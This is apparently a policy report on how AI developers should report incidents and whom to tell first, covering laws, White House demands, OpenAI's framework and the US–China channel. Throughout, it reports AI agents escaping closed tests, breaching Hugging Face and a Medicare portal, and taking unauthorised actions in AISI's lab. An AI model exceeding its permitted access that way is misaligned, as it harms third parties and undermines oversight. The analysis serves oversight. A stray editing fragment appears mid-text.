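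GovAI makes a broader criticism. It argues that current regimes do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that anyone independent investigates them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, breached organisations and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. This is good evidence of gaps in what the public hears, but weaker evidence about what regulators hear, because the laws keep most reports confidential and a regulator could have received one without announcing it. The California officials' statement about Hugging Face is better evidence of what regulators hear.

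GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near-misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.
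7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and make sure that lessons reach the whole industry.

The first two would probably have required the May escapes to be reported. The fourth could shorten the delay in detection, which no existing deadline covers. Hugging Face spent several days investigating an attacker it could not identify, and a reliable way to trace the agents might have led it to OpenAI sooner.

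The seventh also reveals a gap in the EU rules. According to GovAI, the rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, nor do they require an independent external investigation. A developer can therefore give the AI Office a complete account while its rivals keep running similar tests without a warning.

If OpenAI and Anthropic really are looking into tens of thousands of incidents, as Axios's unnamed sources said, a trigger wide enough to cover every near-miss could overwhelm a small state office. This is the best argument for the narrow criteria that the Frontier Model Forum prefers. Arnold and Llerena reply that a wide trigger is manageable if each report takes little work, and they suggest periodic reports in which companies can combine and anonymise lesser events. That seems right for most near-misses. It works less well when an outsider needs to act,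 since an anonymous entry in a quarterly report won't help a company find an agent in its own systems.

They also think many incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, could be reported to the authorities on a relaxed timetable so that engineers can focus on containing the problem. Where fast reporting would interfere with that work, a simple notice could come first and the details later. This is reasonable for a regulator that mainly wants to learn from the event, but not for the victim, whose staff may be trying to contain the same attack on their own systems.

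A duty to report that starts when a company discovers an incident can also discourage it from looking. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar concern about reporting duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment. If no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a poor one or none at all. Likewise, a company that searches its old logs thoroughly for stray agents will find more incidents that it must report. GovAI's proposals on data preservation and safe harbours would reduce the incentive not to look, though the brief recommends piloting safe harbours, which suggests that their effect is still uncertain.

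### The White House demand

On 9 October, the Super Intelligence Force went much further than any of these laws by telling all AI companies to "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. In its statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full, the Force called notification and remediation "not optional" and warned that it would not tolerate delay.

The statement covers more than deaths, injuries and large losses. Unlike the state and EU laws, it also names the affected entities and the public as recipients, and it tells Anthropic to provide remediation services to those entities and to any Americans harmed. It tells other companies to disclose and report incidents immediately but doesn't list the recipients. The natural reading is that the same expectations apply to every company, but one that told only the government could argue that it had complied.

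The statement does not define an incident, say when the time limit for reporting begins, or name a penalty. It cites as its authority the federal government's general responsibilities and a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies. The memorandum appears to be the White House accord of September, which is voluntary. So the demand makes clear what the administration wants, but it's hard to see what would happen if a company ignored it.

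Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. Counting from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, will build a reporting system for the laboratories, meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Stan also relays a White House account, cited by Bloomberg, that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

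Michael's assignment differs from the demand of 9 October, which allowed almost no head start. An early-warning system for the government is a form of advance access. It can be compatible with the demand if the company tells the affected party at the same time, but the design would have to require this.

Two days after the meeting, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Force, gave a television interview. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, with the visa applications as an example of why they might be needed. The demand that was "not optional" on 9 October was therefore still being considered as a legal requirement on 17 October.

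The Force met again on 12 November. Michael described progress towards national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to a government statement that Reuters cited. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that the statement did not specify whether reporting would be voluntary, and that Reuters reported no decisions or timetable.

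Accounts of this meeting disagree about who would get relief from legal liability. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story, describes options to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk relays a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed official, that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious incidents.

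A third account, Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, is closer to Reuters's. It describes relief from enforcement for companies attacked because AI has overwhelmed their defences. On that reading, the policy would protect an organisation in Hugging Face's position, but would help OpenAI only if OpenAI itself were attacked. The accounts may also describe parts of one broad proposal, because an AI company can be both a victim and a source of attacks. The available evidence better supports the reading that relief is for victims, but doesn't rule out relief for developers.

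The answer would affect who tells the government first. Protecting victims makes it safer for them to report an attack before anyone knows who is behind it, as Hugging Face did. Protecting developers would encourage reports from the companies that can identify the agents. Until an agency publishes its terms, a developer that reports expecting immunity is taking a risk. One of the Force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which according to Shorouk had already laid the groundwork for legal action against AI companies over product safety. A report to the Force may therefore reach an official whose agency could use it against the company.

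On 3 December, members of the Force met the companies that had signed the accord. CNA (2026), again using Reuters reporting, lists the dates they set. By 31 December, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. None of these milestones covers telling anyone about an incident. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still describes the accord as nonbinding.

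Auditors who monitor a company's models from the inside are still likely to learn of some incidents before the public does. The announced dates don't specify what auditors may do with that knowledge, so a company hiring one this winter should specify it in the contract.

### OpenAI's own deadlines

OpenAI published a disclosure framework on 16 September, along with the six examples of unexpected behaviour (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). The framework has three tracks and commits OpenAI to publishing within 6 or 12 business days, but allows longer when third parties are involved.

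Ignoring holidays, 6 business days is 8 to 10 calendar days, and 12 business days is 16 to 18. If the clock starts on discovery, that would be much faster than in the batch OpenAI released with the framework, where the dated examples had taken 38 to 114 days. The schedule also gives the public more than any of the laws in the table, none of which requires a developer to publish incident reports.

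The framework is limited because it allows extra time when an incident involves third parties. OpenAI could have claimed that time in all three cases described earlier, since Hugging Face, the German wiki and the Medicare portal all belonged to third parties. The short deadlines apply most firmly to incidents that stayed inside the company, when usually nobody outside needs help.

Extra time for repairs helps a third party only if it already knows about the weakness, and a publication deadline doesn't guarantee that. A company could spend the extra time investigating and tell the third party a day before everyone else. The extension would be much easier to defend if OpenAI could use it only after notifying the third party.

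The framework is also OpenAI's own policy, so the company can change it, and it doesn't bind anyone else. Outsiders can still hold OpenAI to it by checking whether the company published within the promised number of days, provided that OpenAI also publishes the date it discovered the incident.

### What the developer still decides

In the earlier example, an AI agent entered a hospital supplier's ordering system during a test. If the agent hurt nobody, California's law probably requires no report, and the EU Act may not either. A developer that had signed the EU code might have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the agent cancelled an order and a patient was injured as a result, the incident could count as a loss of control, and California's 15-day deadline would apply. If patients were still in danger, the developer would have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

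The California and EU rules do not give the supplier a right to hear from the developer in any of these situations, even though the supplier is the one that can restore the order. The existing duties are written for oversight, so the information goes to officials who can investigate a company or revise a rule. The people who could limit the damage in the first few hours depend on the developer's judgement, a contract, or their own security staff to find out.

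The Medicare case shows how badly that judgement can go. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after its discovery and then notified the Australian government by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. A report to California or the AI Office would not have met Australia's need, and neither authority had a clear duty to pass the news on. A first notice should also go to a named contact who will read it.

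As with the supplier, sharing with rival developers, outside evaluators and governments elsewhere is mostly voluntary, and legal protection for it in the United States may be weakening. CNA reported in November that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about digital threats with one another and with the government, was due to expire in December 2026. A company that relies on the Act to warn a rival needs to confirm that it is still in force.

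Governments can also pass reports on, so people beyond the first official recipient may read a developer's confidential report. California can send a report to its governor, its legislature or the federal government. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU Act lets the Commission and member states share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, while some US state laws restrict what a state may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. They think those restrictions are a mistake, because a state agency often lacks the expertise or authority to act on what it receives.

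The deadlines in California and the EU set the latest time by which an authority must be told about an incident, but they do not require that it be told first. A developer with 15 days to report to California can therefore call the hospital supplier on the first day.

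## Deciding which governments should see a report early

A developer can also tell a government more than the law requires, or tell one it has no legal duty to inform. Two proposals describe what a government might do with this early knowledge. Both predate the incidents of 2026, so they rest on argument and comparisons with other industries, not on experience with AI incidents.

### Two proposals

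Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes requiring companies to tell a US government agency about an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. Before releasing a model, a company would write a *national security case*, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident.

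This should be easier to apply than the definitions in the state laws, because staff can check an event against claims the company has already written down rather than judge whether it could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. Ortega acknowledges that a company could avoid reporting by claiming very little. To prevent this, the agency might review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Ortega doesn't specify how far an event has to weaken a claim before the company must report it.

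The company would send its first notice through an emergency phone line or to an inbox that someone watches around the clock. The notice would cover the events leading up to the incident, its effects, and what the company has done so far. If the harm is continuing, the agency would coordinate containment. Once the danger has passed, the agency could investigate with access to the company's records and the model, and order every developer with the same weakness to make changes.

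Ortega works through an invented example in which an attacker uses a model to write deceptive emails to the staff of an electricity grid. In its national security case, the company had claimed that its safeguards would prevent this. Six hours after discovering the misuse, the company phones the agency to describe the attack, the steps it has taken to block it, and what it knows about the attacker. The agency warns the grid operator, checks that the attack has not yet happened, and passes the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days after the first notice, the agency begins to investigate the cause.

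The 24-hour deadline is close to those in other dangerous industries. US nuclear plants must report incidents within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health that an organism has escaped containment. But the nuclear regulator has also kept at least two inspectors at every plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A government that copied the deadline without hiring comparable staff would get the notices but could do little about them.

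The regime would also not have covered some of the best-known incidents of 2026. It applies only to publicly released models, and the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications both happened during testing. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write national security cases that cover internal use too, and the incidents since Ortega wrote are a good reason to do so.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader system that covers routine information as well as incidents. Governments would receive everything, including details of how companies train their models and what they plan to use them for. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents, near-misses and safeguards, but not the commercially sensitive details of training. A developer would have to contribute its own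 information to receive anyone else's.

Under this system, an incident report for rivals would describe the dangerous behaviour but leave out the model's design and training data. It could also omit the company's name, although trusted government offices would still see the name. Experts from universities and civil society would read the reports and help governments decide what to ask for.

| | 24-hour incident regime | Responsible reporting framework |
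| --- | --- | --- |
| What sets it off | An event that weakens a claim in a released model's national security case | Incidents and near-misses, plus routine information about risks and development |
| What the government gets | A first notice, then access to records and the model | All of the information, including training details |
| What other developers get | Orders to fix the same weakness | Information on incidents and safeguards, if they contribute their own |
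| What outside experts get | Nothing specified | Much the same as other developers |
| What the public gets | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| When the government hears | Within 24 hours of discovery | Left open |

Kolt and colleagues would give governments more information than anyone else, but they don't say governments should get it first. They ask whether governments should receive reports on a different timetable from developers and experts, but they don't answer the question. Ortega's deadline for telling the government, like existing legal deadlines, doesn't require telling the government before anyone else.

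### What a government could do with a head start

The case for telling a government before the public is that the government can warn other people at risk, force a company to contain the problem, and compare reports from several companies. These tasks take very different amounts of time, and only some of them require the government to see the report early.

Warning others is the most convincing reason to show a government a report early, but its strength depends on what the developer already knows. A developer that can see which systems its agents touched can contact the owners itself, as OpenAI said it was doing after the Hugging Face breach. A government can help more when the developer knows what kind of organisation is at risk but not which ones. Suppose the agent in the hospital example got into the supplier's system through a weakness in ordering software that hundreds of other suppliers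 also use. The developer has no list of those suppliers, and their staff might ignore a call from an AI company they have never dealt with. A national cybersecurity agency is more likely to have the contacts and to be taken seriously. A day or two is probably enough time to start warning people, provided somebody reads the notice when it arrives.

The evidence that governments can contain an incident quickly is more mixed, as Ortega's examples from other fields show. US aviation officials closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center in 2001. The partial evacuation around Three Mile Island came about 56 hours after the accident, and Singapore began quarantining people within a month of its first SARS case in 2003. The fastest response came from an agency that already directed air traffic every day, and no government office has that kind of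 control over AI agents.

The US government has shown that it can get a model switched off quickly, but not that it can do so precisely. On 12 June 2026 it barred anyone who was not a US national from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But the ban was an export control, prompted by worries about what the models could do, and it also cut off security staff in allied countries.

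In most incidents, the developer can stop its own agents faster than an official can order it to. Government power matters more if the developer refuses, if another company is running the model, or if the harm has spread to something like a power grid. But a developer that refuses to stop its agents is unlikely to report the incident promptly, so a government's power to force containment is a weaker reason for voluntary advance access than for mandatory access.

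Comparing reports across companies is a good reason to give a government detailed reports, but usually not a reason to give them early. In 2026, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of closed tests, and an office that read both companies' reports might have noticed the pattern. It could have noticed it just as well by getting the reports on the day of publication, with a confidential annex for anything too sensitive to publish. Even in Ortega's fast-moving example, the investigation starts after 20 days.

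The exception is when a victim and a developer each know only part of what happened. In July, Hugging Face reported an unknown attacker to law enforcement at least four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. An office that had received both that report and an earlier notice from OpenAI that its agents were getting onto the internet might have connected the two sooner. That would have required both to reach the same office, and a police force and an AI regulator would not necessarily share what they receive.

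### Which office could act in time

Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient should understand the technology, be able to keep the information secure, have the staff and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to respond impartially. They say governments will have to build this combination over time. None of the obvious candidates clearly has it yet.

In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, is probably the office with the most relevant expertise. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the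 parent institute has been filling in since. CAISSI might be able to interpret a technical report, but it is not set up to phone hundreds of hospital suppliers over a weekend.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has more political influence, and a company is unlikely to ignore its calls. But its reporting system is still being built, and its authority over the companies is unclear. A developer that sends it a first notice today relies on officials to find the right technical and emergency staff elsewhere in government.

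In Europe, the AI Office has legal powers that CAISI lacks. But in April some of its own officials thought it had too few staff, and ranked too low in the EU's hierarchy, to handle a major crisis, according to a Politico report cited in LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The office's enforcement powers, which began in August, give it more leverage over companies but don't by themselves add staff.

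Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the opposite problem. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks it has more overall capacity than CAISI. But it depends on companies volunteering their models, which led the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex to write that it "has no teeth". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes both.

The best recipient also depends on the type of incident. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be better recipients in their own fields than one central office. If an agent has broken into outside systems, the developer should probably send the first notice to a cybersecurity agency and the full report to an AI testing body, because the staff who can issue an immediate warning can seldom also work out why the agent behaved as it did, which may take weeks.

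A developer can find out most of this before an incident by asking each office who reads notices outside working hours and what that person could do in the following 24 hours. If the office would only circulate the notice and schedule a meeting, a head start of several days has little safety value. Officials might still want time to prepare for worried callers, which is reasonable but takes only a few hours.

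### The risk that a government exploits what it receives

People in software security have argued for years about which governments should learn of flaws early. Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021 give makers of network products 48 hours to report a newly discovered flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, usually well before a repair is ready. *Sleight of Hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), traces how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including some with ties to China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws. Microsoft inferred this from timing, since outsiders cannot see where the hackers learned of each flaw, but the sharing does give the intelligence service an opportunity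 to exploit reported flaws.

The EU faced a similar objection to its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital components. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Both go to a national computer-security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In an open letter in 2023, dozens of security specialists warned that governments would hold a running list of unrepaired flaws, which intelligence services might use and hackers might steal. They wanted the EU to ban the use of the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes, and to start the deadline only once a fix was available.

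Supporters of early reporting can answer that attackers are already using these flaws, so keeping them from the authorities mostly leaves other victims unprepared. The final law kept the 24-hour warning but lets the team that receives it delay sharing it with other countries for security reasons. This seems to be a reasonable compromise if the receiving team is trustworthy, but otherwise of little help.

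AI incident reports carry less of this risk on average, because many of them contain nothing an attacker could use. A report about a false police tip, for example, would embarrass the developer but be of little use to an intelligence service. But a report on an agent that found a new way into widely used software is as sensitive as any flaw report, and perhaps more so if it also shows how to get a model to find other ways in.

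A developer can reduce the danger by first telling an agency which product is at risk and whom to contact, without explaining how to break in. The developer can hold the technical details until the product is repaired, or share them only with the defenders helping to repair it. Kolt and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could send information about dangerous capabilities to some government offices and not others.

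Agencies that both defend and attack are harder to deal with. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The NSA also co-wrote October's guidance on AI incidents. An American developer therefore can't assume that only foreign governments might exploit a report. A written promise to use a report only for defence is worth having, but the developer has almost no way to check whether the agency keeps it.

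### The risk that a government suppresses or softens a report

CAISI used to publish its assessments of AI models. In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to evaluate models internally. In November, the Associated Press reported that publication had still not resumed. Congress had been asking why since August.

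The centre's independence has also weakened. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office. Under the plan, Cairncross, who had helped to stop the public reports, would supervise some of the people who wrote them. A month later, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally.

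The White House told CNA that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the centre's leadership closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials could alter or bury its findings to please the industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but nobody outside government can check because the assessments are no longer public.

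All of this concerns the government's own assessments. An incident report belongs to the developer, which can publish it whatever CAISSI does. In October, the same administration told companies to disclose their incidents to the public immediately, the opposite of suppressing them. The greater danger is probably that the government will informally ask a company to wait a little longer, or to describe something less bluntly, when that company depends on it for contracts or permission to release its next model.

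The best protection is for the developer to set the publication date before sending the report to any government, and to make clear that the government can comment but not veto. If officials ask for a delay, the developer can agree to a short one for a stated security reason and mention the delay in the published report. It also helps if someone outside that government, such as the independent experts in the framework from Kolt and colleagues, has the same document, because officials have less to gain by asking for changes if they know others have read the original.

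### When the government is a victim or a customer

The US State Department learned about the visa applications, and the Australian government learned from OpenAI about the Medicare portal, both as affected parties. The affected agencies had good reason to hear early because they had records to check and accounts to secure. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the government. An affected agency also has a conflict of interest if it then has to judge how serious the incident was, because an honest answer may reveal that its own website was badly protected.

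Governments are also major customers. An agency that relies on a model every day may prefer not to learn, or not to let others learn, that the model is unreliable. Agencies can also be in conflict with a developer. The US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, and Chatham House reported in July that the two were still in a legal battle over it. The department could use a candid account of an Anthropic failure against the company. Meanwhile, the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's model. A single notice to the US government could therefore have reached both a customer with reason to play down the failure and an opponent in court with reason to exaggerate it.

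Developers can handle this by treating the victim and the overseer as separate recipients, even when they belong to the same state. The affected agency gets the same first notice as any other victim. An office with no stake in the contract or the website gets the information it needs to judge the developer's conduct. Neither should have to rely on the other for the report. Ortega's proposal would send everything to one agency, which is simpler and faster, but the law would need a fallback for incidents where that agency is a victim.

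### The home state and the state where harm fell

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and their home government has the most power over them. It can inspect a company's offices, demand its records or stop it from releasing a model. These powers are good reasons for the home government to receive a full report, but weaker reasons for it to hear about harm abroad before the country where the harm happened.

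With a day's extra notice, the government of that country can better secure its own systems, warn local organisations and help the people affected. The home government mostly can't do these things. If the agent in the hospital example entered a Portuguese supplier's system, a cybersecurity team in Portugal could alert other suppliers within hours, while an American office would first have to find out whom to contact there.

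The sensible default is to send the same first notice to both governments at the same time, after or alongside the notice to the supplier. This makes it harder for the home government to hold back bad news for diplomatic reasons. The first notice can leave out security flaws and details of the model's abilities, which the home government may object to revealing to foreigners. The technical detail in a full report could be harder to share if an export order like June's were in force, so a developer would need legal advice before sending it abroad.

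Sometimes the developer won't know which countries were harmed. An agent may have used a server in one country to reach a company in another whose customers live in a third. Waiting for a complete list would penalise the countries identified first, so it makes more sense to notify each government as soon as the developer identifies its country as affected.

### Allies, and the disputes over Mythos

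The disputes over access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, are the best recent evidence of how allies react when a company leaves them out. However, they did not involve access to incident reports.

Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) puts their number at about 40. Britain's AISI was the only known recipient outside the United States, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. No EU institution was among the partners.

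Europe reacted within weeks of being left out. Info.sk describes calls for Europe to build its own version. In May, a European Commission spokesman said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it had access to Mythos if needed. It did not help relations that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse reports that OpenAI, also in May, offered the Commission access to one of its models.

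Anthropic offered the EU agency ENISA access to Mythos around the end of May. They were still negotiating the terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems, when the US issued its export order on 12 June. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that early testers such as Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept their access to the preview version, while ENISA was cut off. The US lifted the order at the end of June, but ENISA did not start testing Mythos 5 until September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

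Britain had been treated as an insider until then, but AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release either. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. British officials reportedly feared that US companies were turning protectionist in line with the Trump administration. Anthropic gave no public explanation. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, predicted that this would happen again and called any UK strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

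This evidence is limited, because the fears come from unnamed officials, the predictions come from commentators, and nobody measured trust before and after. The British government said publicly that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's newest model. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told European lawmakers that the lack of access was no "doomsday", since companies were already using less capable models to fix their software.

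The disputes suggest that unexplained and reversed decisions cause trouble of their own. The EU was refused access, then offered it, then lost the offer for reasons unrelated to its conduct. British officials weren't told why they had lost access they used to have, and guessed that the reason was protectionism. A developer that plans to share incident reports with only some allies can avoid part of this trouble by publishing its criteria in advance, so that governments it doesn't notify can see why. For example, it could commit to notifying any government whose territory or systems the incident affected.

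A model like Mythos is a valuable tool, so a government without it loses something even if nothing goes wrong. An incident report is worth much less to a country that the incident never reached, and leaving that country out should cause less resentment than denying it the model. But if the incident did reach the country, keeping the report from its government would be worse than withholding a model, because its people would be exposed without knowing it.

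Allies can also be sources of information. In August, AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory. Kolt and colleagues' rule is that only developers who contribute information should receive it, and this could apply to governments too. An institute that tells a company about problems it finds has a fair claim to hear about related ones, and it may know enough to improve the full report before publication. But each extra government adds people who could leak the report, so this argument supports early access for only a few institutes with relevant evidence, not for every allied government.

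### Rivals, and the US–China channel

Even a rival government may need early notice of a failure. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network by accident, Chinese officials may take it for a deliberate attack. Telling them quickly that the break-in was accidental and has stopped could prevent a dangerous response.

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House announced it on 25 September, along with a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical, though the American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text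 to "AI incidents". Neither statement defines an incident in the passages quoted.

` text's source title, if any, and there is none.
- Officials, not statements, now do the saying.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the dialogue to move forward when the two presidents met in Shenzhen the following week. On the eve of that meeting, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*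 (2026).

Specialists disagree about what should trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at the Medicare portal, had it happened in China, would probably have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. The lower threshold gives more warning, but it could also fill the channel with minor cases and lead both sides to ignore it.

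Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. An alert about an accident only works if the other side believes it, and a bare statement may not be enough, because a government that had ordered an attack would also have a reason to call it an accident. Evidence such as the agent's start time and the addresses it used would help, because the other side could check it against its own logs. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well both governments protect sensitive information, which limits how much evidence either will want to send.

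Triolo also points out that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, so its government can warn China only about incidents that a company chooses to report, a state passes on, or officials find themselves. China's flaw-reporting rule gives its government early knowledge of software weaknesses, but reporting a flaw is different from reporting what an AI agent has done.

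The channel does not give companies a way to contact a foreign victim. If an American developer's agent entered the ordering system of a supplier in Shanghai, the news would have to reach the supplier through an American office and then a Chinese one. Either government could withhold it, so the supplier would still be better off if the developer phoned directly.

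## Deciding which companies and outside experts should see a report early

After telling the affected party and the governments that need to know, a developer can also warn other companies and outside experts. Most of them have no right to the information, but some could use it to prevent a second incident. Nearly all of them could also use it for their own gain.

For each candidate, the developer should work out what the recipient would do with a head start, how it could use the report for private advantage, and what would later show that choosing it was a mistake. There is little direct evidence, since none of the 2026 timelines records a developer warning a rival, a utility or a security firm before the public. The best evidence comes from how companies share information about flaws in AI models and give access to unreleased models.

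### Other frontier developers

Rival developers run the most similar systems and tests, so they are the most likely to have the same problem. In the hospital example, two rivals use the same testing contractor. If they received a technical note, they could stop their tests that day and search their logs for agents that had already escaped.

If OpenAI had warned its rivals in May or June 2026 that its agents were getting onto the internet, Anthropic might have found its own January incident before August, though it might also have searched the wrong records.

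A rival can also gain an advantage from seeing a report early. It learns that a competitor's model has failed, perhaps while both companies are bidding for the same customer, and may learn what an unreleased model can do. The developer can limit this advantage by writing to a named safety engineer and describing only what to look for.

If a rival uses details of the incident in a sales pitch, the developer clearly chose badly. Giving early access to a rival that does nothing with it is also a mistake. This mistake is less obvious but easier to detect, because the developer can ask each recipient afterwards which tests it paused and which logs it searched. If a rival repeatedly has nothing to report, the developer can give it only the public version in future.

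### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's six members already have a private channel for this kind of warning, under an agreement they signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. The last category comes closest to incidents because it includes offensive hacking and the ability to act autonomously.

Incidents have no category of their own, so a report about an agent that broke into a company's servers would probably count as information about hacking or autonomy. A report about a model that sent police a false homicide tip might not fit any category, even though a rival company whose model can send emails would want to know about it.

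The permitted uses suit incident reports better. The Frontier Model Forum says they include evaluating models, improving systems that detect unusual behaviour, and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems, which is what a rival should do after a warning. Using the information to win customers is not on the list. But the full agreement is not public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't check whether or how members enforce these limits.

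The closest known precedent for giving rivals advance access to a report is the "preliminary briefings" described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. These briefings covered members' publications, including Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms, but the announcement does not specify how much advance notice they received or what they did with it.

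Later accounts are not much more specific. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, judged that details of how Frontier Model Forum members implemented and used the agreement were unclear. In February 2026, the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and said this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. It gave no numbers and no example of a harm that sharing had prevented.

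In July 2026, other AI executives were demanding more detail from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. That suggests the private channel had not given everyone what they needed, although some of those executives may have worked for companies outside the Forum.

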